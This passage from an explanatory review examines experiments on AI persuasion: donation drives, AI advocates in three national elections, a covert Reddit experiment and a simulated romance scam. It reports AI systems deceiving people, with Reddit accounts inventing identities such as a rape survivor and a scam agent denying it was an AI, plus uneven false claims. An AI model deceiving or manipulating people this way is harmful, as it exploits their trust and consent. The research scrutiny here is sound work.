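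About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation.

Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. But, as in the policy conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers were instructed to lie, so the experiment doesn't test whether donors reward deception.

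### Candidates in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. They ran the experiment before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 and said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

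The table compares people who talked to one candidate's AI advocate with people who talked to the other's. The Canadian and Polish effects are for the standard version of the AI, but the participant numbers include people who talked to other versions.

| Election | Participants | Difference in preference | Difference in intended votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 |
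| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | Carney 8.4 points, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski 9.5 points, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Because the two advocates argued for opposite sides, each one's effect was smaller than the difference between them. If they were equally persuasive, each American advocate changed preferences by only about 1.4 points.

The American candidates were probably too familiar for a short conversation to change many minds. The researchers also tested a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelics. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who heard the case for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who heard the case for a no vote.

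The AI was less persuasive when it had to avoid facts and evidence. The difference in preference fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This matches the earlier finding that conversations full of information change political opinions most.

The AI had instructions to be truthful but still made some inaccurate claims. In all three countries, it made more of them when supporting the candidate on the right. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Vargiu and Nai, who warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" because of imbalances in models' knowledge.

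The accuracy scores call for some caution because the AI fact-checker sometimes penalised opinion as well as error. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, partly for being "subjective and heavily biased", and 0 to one praising Trump's integrity. Its score of 25 for a claim that Harris supported Medicare for All was better justified, because she had since dropped that policy.

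Even if accuracy had been scored without error, the difference in accuracy couldn't show whether false claims win votes, because the advocates also differed in the candidate they supported and the evidence available to them.

### What remained after a month

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later. They estimated that about a third of the change in preference remained, or a quarter assuming that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view.

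These estimates come from the correlation between each person's immediate change and their later change, which can make persuasion look more durable than it is. Suppose a voter's real preference is 60, but she carelessly sets the slider to 50 before the conversation. If she answers 60 both right after it and a month later, she seems to have been permanently persuaded, although her view never changed. Adjusting for her first answer doesn't fully solve this, because both later answers reflect the real preference that the first one missed.

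Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. In that comparison, 26% of the original effect on preference remained, or about three-quarters of a point, which was not significantly different from zero. The group that had heard the case for Harris was still 3 points more likely to intend to vote for her, but there was no lasting difference in intended votes for Trump. Some of the effect may have lasted, but the evidence is much weaker than "a third remained" suggests.

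### From intention to vote

Lin and colleagues measured voting intentions but did not check whether anyone voted. People who say they would vote for a candidate may later hear the other side and change their minds, or may not vote at all.

Among American supporters of each candidate, those who talked to their own side's advocate afterwards rated their chances of voting about 2 points higher, on a 0 to 100 scale, than those who talked to the opposing one. Many had already put their chances at 100%, so their ratings could not rise. The differences in Canada were not significant, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's supporters showed a clear increase.

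According to Nature Asia, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. That might have made some of them wary, although they were being paid to listen.

### Unannounced AI accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the most realistic and most controversial experiment on people who had not agreed to take part. Over several months from late 2024, they posted well over 1,000 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their accounts did not reveal that an AI had written the comments.

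Users of the forum can award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind, so a delta is both a sign of belief change and a reward. The researchers compared three versions of the AI. The first received only the original post. The second tailored its reply to the poster's age, gender, politics and other characteristics, which another AI had guessed from their posting history. The third imitated comments that had previously earned deltas. In a draft summary, the researchers reported that the AI versions earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters did.

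Outsiders can't properly check that figure, because the researchers abandoned publication after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The comparison with human users is also weak. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to a human or an AI, and ordinary users may write a quick remark without seriously hoping for a delta, while the AI was always trying to persuade. No one could confirm that every poster was a person, or that those who awarded deltas kept their new opinions.

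The accounts deceived people, some by claiming invented identities, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. But the experiment had no matched group of AI comments without false identities, so it doesn't show how much the deception helped. Someone who awards a delta to a supposed rape survivor may be moved by the argument, the testimony or sympathy for the writer.

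The forum's users had invited disagreement from real people, not AI. The moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, and guessed users' personal characteristics to influence them.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had read every comment before posting it to check that it wasn't harmful. They apologised for breaking the rule but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so.

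Their argument for secrecy is a reasonable defence of hiding AI authorship, since people may react differently to a labelled comment. It is a much weaker defence of the invented trauma, because testing whether AI arguments change minds did not require claiming that the writer had survived a rape.

### A week with a simulated scammer

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) also hid an AI's identity in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, but from people who had agreed to join a study. They studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks or months befriending someone online, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform.

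The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would exchange WhatsApp messages with two people, each for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made typing errors, waited before replying, went offline at night and restarted the conversation after a long silence. If anyone asked, it denied being an AI.

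The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Both partners had a false backstory and a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. No one tried to take participants' money. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about the deception and offered to delete their data.

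| Outcome among 22 participants | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Higher (*p* = 0.007) | Lower |
| Emotional trust | Higher (*p* = 0.004) | Lower |
| Sense that the partner was reliable | Not significantly different (*p* = 0.076) | |
| Installed the app | 46% | 18% |

The percentages for the app correspond to ten people who installed the AI's recommendation and four who installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but whether it is depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test for paired answers gives *p* = 0.03. If even one of them did not, *p* is at least 0.07. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human recommended a puzzle game.

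The weak-opponent problem is also serious here. The human partners were doing this as part of their normal jobs, while the researchers acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and often work under criminals who force them to meet quotas. Another ten people, nearly a third of those enrolled, left before the end, and the results don't include them.

Participants rewarded the AI, with most sending it 70% to 80% of their messages and one describing its company as "almost addictive". But both partners were deceiving them, so the experiment can't show whether deception earned more trust than honesty would have. Participants also rated their trust before they learned of the deception, so the ratings can't show whether they would have condoned it. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

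For the same paper, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an AI that ran an entire scam, and insiders said forced labour was still cheaper.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments that force participants to pay attention to the message measure only acceptance.

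The researchers compared chatbots with videos to measure acceptance. In an experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher changed opinions by about the same amount, both immediately and five weeks later. In another experiment on three issues, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did as well as a chatbot or slightly better. News coverage such as Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* seems to contradict these results, but the candidate experiments had no group that watched advertisements, so they support only an indirect comparison with other studies.

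Chen and colleagues then estimated what it would cost to recruit people for a conversation. They assumed that every 20 conversations would win one vote, based on the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks.

| How the chatbot finds people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram owner Meta's advertising | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment offered | $2.64 | $53 |
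| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

They estimated that video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter. An advertisement costs about 5 cents per view, and they assumed that its effect outside a survey is 1% as large as in one. The 5-point effect then becomes 0.05 points, or one vote per 2,000 views.

The comparison doesn't establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes, because the chatbot's apparent advantage depends on that 1%. It was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. At the median, video advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside a survey, although people who came from Meta seemed less engaged than those from Prolific. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14% of what the survey measured, it would cost between about $340 and $530 per persuaded voter.

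The recruitment figures are more informative. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering payment, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

### From one conversation to a whole town

A simple invented calculation shows how much these steps matter. The town with the diesel buses holds a referendum, and a chatbot raises support for electric buses by 4 percentage points among residents who finish a conversation. The campaign reaches 5% of residents, half of them finish, and a third of the effect remains on polling day. Assuming that those who quit are unaffected, the change across the town is

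4 × 0.05 × 0.5 × ⅓ ≈ 0.03 percentage points

That is about 10 votes among 30,000 voters. Making the chatbot 50% more persuasive would add five votes, while reaching ten times as many people would add 90.

One reply to fears about AI persuasion is that exposure may stay this small, since people ignore most political messages and websites may do more to keep automated accounts out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually vary far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are.

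The counterargument is that nobody has to recruit people who already talk to chatbots every day. If 60% of the residents asked their usual chatbot about the buses and read the whole answer, the same 4-point effect would change support by 4 × 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.8 points, or 240 votes, which could decide a close referendum.

But a campaign can't simply buy this kind of exposure. The company that runs the chatbot controls what it says, and ordinary answers may cover both sides or lean different ways in different products. Everyday use therefore removes the exposure limit mainly for AI developers and anyone who can influence their models. Repeated conversations might also strengthen or weaken the effect, which these experiments didn't test.

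Deception can get an AI an audience even if it adds nothing to the argument. On Reddit, moderators would have removed comments that openly came from an AI. Few people looking for friendship would spend a week confiding in a partner that disclosed it was a program using a scammer's methods. A laboratory experiment that guarantees both the honest and the deceptive chatbot an audience does not measure this advantage.

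### Deception and persuasion in these experiments

Only one of these studies randomly varied whether an AI lied. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had some chatbots identify themselves as AI and others claim to be human. The false claim made no difference to persuasion, either immediately (0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.06) or five weeks later. The two versions had separate instructions, so the claim may not have been the only difference between them. The lie also concerned the chatbot's identity rather than the evidence.

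| Study | Deception involved | Honest version for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | None instructed | Not applicable |
| Candidates | Unintended false claims | None |
| Reddit | Hidden AI, invented identities | None |
| Simulated scam | Hidden AI, invented identities | None |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Some chatbots claimed to be human | Chatbots that said they were AI |

The results fit the laboratory evidence on persuasion fairly well. Claude beat professional canvassers at raising money, just as AI had beaten them at changing opinions. The results could have differed, since the petition experiments found almost no relation between effects on attitudes and effects on action. Claude also had different instructions for the two tasks, so the results don't show that the same conversation would both raise money and change opinions.

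The amounts are harder to compare. The DeepMind experiments found little effect on donations to political campaigns, but the campaigns were fictitious and the comparison group had read one-sided arguments. Using a well-known charity or comparing the AI with a neutral chat could make its effect look larger. Debunking conspiracy theories greatly changed what people said they would post, but those posts were not published outside the experiment.

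A donation experiment could test deception with a small change. The AI would cite the charity's real results to half the participants and invented ones to the rest, with the same amount of evidence and the same tone. After the first decision, the researchers would tell everyone which figures were real and let them change their donation before any money moved. People might leave their donation unchanged because they support the charity, so the researchers should also ask them to rate the AI again and choose whether to use it for their next donation.
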